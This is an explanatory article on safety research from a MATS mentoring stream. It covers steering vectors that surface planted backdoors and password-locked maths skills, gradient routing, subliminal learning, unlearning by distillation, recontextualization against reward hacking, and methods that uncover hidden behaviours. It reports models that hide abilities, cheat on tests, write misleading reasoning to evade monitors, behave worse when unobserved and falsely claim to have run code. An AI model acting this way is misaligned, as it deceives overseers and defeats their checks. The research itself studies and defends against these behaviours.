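From 2024, the stream's scholars worked mostly on finding abilities that models have but don't normally use, and on removing abilities so that they stay removed. Of those whose next jobs are public, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler went to Anthropic, and Luke Marks went to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

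### Andrew Mack and hidden behaviour

Andrew Mack, a scholar in MATS 5.0, wanted to find behaviours that researchers had not already thought of, including backdoors that make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Activation addition could not do this because it needs someone to choose a contrast first, such as "Love" and "Hate".

The method in Mack's first post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), needs no labelled examples and can work with a single prompt. It adds a vector to the activations at an early layer, then adjusts the vector until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. The vector's length stays fixed at a chosen value R:

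find the vector θ of length R that maximises ‖later activations with θ − later activations without θ‖

Most random changes to an early layer fade as they pass through a network. A change that still has a large effect many layers later probably affects something the model uses. Mack trained a series of vectors that caused these lasting changes and read the model's output with each one. Some vectors brought out planted backdoors, and some overrode the model's safety training.

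Mack argued in the comments that a vector is more useful to an auditor than a strange prompt that produces a strange reply. Any one reply might be a fluke, but the auditor can apply a vector to many inputs and see whether the behaviour recurs. The main practical difficulty was choosing the vector's length, R, which Mack at first had no automatic way to do. If R is too small, the vector does nothing, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

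Deep causal transcoding, which Mack developed during the MATS extension, came with a procedure for choosing the length and was also much faster. It fits a small network that imitates what a stretch of ten or more layers does to an added vector θ:

change in later activations ≈ sum over all units of α × f(v · θ) × u

Each unit has an input direction v and an output direction u. The product v · θ measures how far the added vector θ points along v. The function f and the weight α convert this into the amount by which the unit pushes later activations along u. For example, one unit might link "the password is missing" to "hide the ability". The input directions then serve as steering vectors. Mack could learn 512 of them on a model with 7 billion parameters in about 30 seconds, using one high-end chip.

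Mack tested this on a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that solved maths problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model solved 3% of the problems in a standard benchmark. The best vector raised that to 23%, which Mack counts as recovering 32% of the locked performance. This shows that steering can reach an ability that ordinary prompts do not. An auditor would have had a harder task, because the 23% came from the best of many vectors. The method also tends to find whatever theme its prompts share, so the auditor would already have to suspect that the model was hiding something about maths.

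Mack published deep causal transcoding in December 2024. About three months later, Mack wrote in a forum comment that the current priority was drawing out more complex behaviour that unfolds over many words. Mack's later work is unconfirmed.

### Gradient routing

A developer who finds a dangerous ability still has to remove it, which is difficult when the ability depends on parameters throughout the network. The MATS 6.0 scholars Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul and Joseph Miller tried to control where a network stores an ability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lists all four as core contributors.

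Their method changes one step of ordinary training:

1. The network reads an example and makes a prediction, using all its parts as usual.
2. The training program compares the prediction with the right answer and works backwards through the layers, calculating a correction for each part.
3. A mask chosen for that kind of example multiplies the corrections on their way back. A 1 lets a correction through and a 0 blocks it.
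4. The program updates the network with whatever corrections are left.

Suppose a training example produces corrections of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3 for three neurons, and its mask is 0, 0, 1. Only the third neuron learns from that example. If every example about viruses has the same mask, knowledge about viruses should collect in the third neuron, and the developer can delete that neuron after training.

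The group first tried this on a small model that writes children's stories. A fifth of its training stories mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, directed what the model learned about forests into them, and deleted them at the end. When the group had labelled every forest story, leaving those stories out of training gave a more robust result. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better, because a model trained without the labelled stories still learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing also made the model worse at writing stories on other subjects.

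Gradient routing can work with missing labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In one model, the group routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations. After training, that position was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

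A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The group routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, deleted those neurons, and briefly trained the model on general text to repair the damage. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 20 training steps on two virology texts. The model's prediction error remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.032 higher on general text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the error calculation only reduced the virology increase to 0.171, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

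The effect is modest, although Cloud and colleagues call these results striking. An increase of 0.182 means that the model assigns about 17% less probability on average to the correct next word in virology texts, so it still retains a good deal of virology knowledge.

The group also trained an agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts in a small grid, where a supervisor could see only some of the outcomes and the agent could tell which ones. With ordinary training, the agent avoided ghosts only when the supervisor could see the outcome, and otherwise went to nearby ones. Gradient routing put going to diamonds and going to ghosts in separate modules, so the group could use the diamond module alone. When the supervisor saw 5% of outcomes, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision. It is a toy problem, however, and switching off part of a more complicated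 agent might leave it unable to act sensibly.

Anyone using gradient routing has to choose the data, the region and the strength of the mask before training, and the results are sensitive to all three. At the MATS symposium in March 2026, other scholars nonetheless proposed using gradient routing to isolate and disable bad behaviour (MATS, 2026).

### Alex Cloud and subliminal learning

Cloud had more experience than most scholars when he joined the stream. He had a doctorate in statistics from North Carolina State University and had worked at Amazon and the game developer Riot Games on applied research in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. He now co-mentors the stream, and in November 2026 MATS listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, working on alignment science.

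Cloud was also lead author on the 2025 paper on subliminal learning, a side effect of distillation. In its best-known experiment, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which had no visible connection with owls, and the student developed the same preference. More worrying traits spread the same way, so checking training data for bad content is not enough to stop one model's faults from passing to another.

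The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same trained network, called a base model. Numbers from a teacher with a different base model generally did not pass on the trait. The condition is common because companies often train new models on the outputs of related older ones.

### Distillation and robust unlearning

The main project of MATS 7.0 used distillation to train a model without passing on unwanted abilities, whereas in subliminal learning distillation passes on too much. Existing unlearning methods mostly teach a model not to show an ability, and a little further training brings it back.

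*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can retain a capability in its parameters even when its behaviour shows no sign of it. The researchers took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to give the same outputs as a model that had seen only English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it.

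A third model, which started from random parameters and learned only from the English model's outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English model. This suggested a practical method of suppressing an ability with ordinary unlearning and then distilling the result into a fresh network. The student learns the teacher's behaviour without acquiring the ability that remains suppressed in the teacher. This fits with subliminal learning requiring a shared base model, since a student with random parameters doesn't share one with its teacher.

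Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

student's starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. A higher α makes the unlearning more robust but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the unlearning was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

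That is still a lot of computation to remove one ability, so the method makes most sense for companies that were going to distil a model anyway. It also did less well on a realistic task, removing knowledge related to weapons from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The treated model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google had used to train the model originally. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a longer training run.

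NeurIPS selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025. Its core contributors were Bruce Lee, Addie Foote, Alex Infanger, Leni Shor, Harish Kamath, Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud. Turner and Cloud list Lee and Infanger in the MATS 7.0 cohort. According to the paper, the core contributors did their work during MATS, but the cohorts of Foote, Shor and Kamath are unconfirmed.

### Recontextualization and misleading reasoning

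The MATS 8.0 scholars turned to faulty rewards. Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz developed recontextualization, which is meant to stop a model from learning to cheat even when training rewards cheating. MATS names both as scholars on the project. Their co-authors include Vladimir Ivanov, Jacob Drori, Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar.

In this method, the model first writes answers under an instruction not to cheat, such as "never hard code test cases". The training program scores the answers as usual, then trains the model on the high-scoring ones as if they were replies to a more permissive instruction, such as one to do anything to pass the tests. The training therefore never rewards the model for cheating against instructions, and honest answers become examples of behaving well even when the prompt allows cheating.

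In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini had to solve programming problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. Only a program that cheated could pass all three. Ordinary training raised the share of cheating solutions to as much as 33%. With the best version of recontextualization, that share was about 11%, and over 53% of the solutions were correct.

Recontextualization is close to inoculation prompting, the remedy in the Anthropic reward-hacking paper, and two groups worked on the methods at about the same time. Both methods give the model permission to cheat during training, but recontextualization also tells it not to cheat when it writes its answers. A developer needs at least a rough idea of how the reward might go wrong, though in one test a general instruction to "overfit" worked better than a description of the exact trick.

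Recontextualization may not help when the reward is already good. In an experiment with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%. The method also made models somewhat worse at following instructions, probably because many training examples pair an instruction with an answer that ignores it. The paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, was a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

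Drori and Marks led a separate project on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but OpenAI had found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI suggested penalising only bad answers, using a monitor that is not shown the reasoning.

Drori, Marks and colleagues found that the reasoning can become misleading even then. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training rewards both. The group's two remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance in two of the three settings they tried.

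### Boyd Kane and Jo Jiao

Boyd Kane and Jo Jiao, scholars in MATS 9.0, worked on the same problem as Mack. Their method, limited-parameter finetuning, tests a model for a particular unwanted behavior, even when the tester doesn't know what triggers it. They presented it at the March 2026 symposium and published the paper in November.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) finetune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small random share of its trainable parameters to change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should need only a small change to do so everywhere, while a model that doesn't has to learn the behaviour from nothing. The method can distinguish the two only when the share is in a middle range, because with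 too few parameters neither model learns and with too many both do.

The group trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave (for instance, by leaving out obvious risks) only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten existing methods of provoking bad behaviour did not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. After training limited to 5% of their parameters, all five showed more of their hidden behaviour than their controls did.

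Kane and colleagues also tested habits that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. When they trained only 5% of its parameters to do this, the behaviour reached 64% of the level produced by training all of them. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had failed to provoke. That contrast may exaggerate how well the method works, since developers train models specifically not to insult people or recommend drugs, which alone could make both behaviours slower to learn. A test on Google's Gemma 3 avoids this problem. Gemma learned to express distress, a known habit of the model, with 5% of its parameters trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

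An auditor would still have to guess the behaviour beforehand, which Mack's method does not require. The auditor would also have to find the right share of parameters, which was 3–10% for most of the planted behaviours but 10–50% for laziness. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Later posts of the other scholars

The table gives the latest confirmed position of the other scholars and core contributors whose positions are public. The entries for Goldman-Wetzler and Marks come from Turner and Cloud, who do not give job titles or starting dates. The other entries come from the affiliations listed on the papers.

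| Person | Project | Latest confirmed position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Goldman-Wetzler | Gradient routing, distillation | Had accepted an offer from Anthropic; at Brown University in June 2025 | By May 2026 |
| Luke Marks | Misleading reasoning | Had accepted work with Redwood Research | By May 2026 |
| Bruce Lee | Distillation | University of Pennsylvania | June 2025 |
| Leni Shor | Distillation | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | June 2025 |
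| Jo Jiao | Limited-parameter finetuning | MATS and University of Chicago | November 2026 |
| Boyd Kane | Limited-parameter finetuning | MATS | November 2026 |

Kane planned to continue the research in London on a MATS extension and then look for a job reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The later posts of Wybitul, Miller, Infanger, Foote, Kamath, Azarbal, Gillioz and Drori are unconfirmed.

Some of these scholars may be among the "several mentees" who, by May 2026, had gone on to the Anthropic Fellows programme, which funds people from outside the company to do safety research for a few months. Turner and Cloud do not name the mentees.
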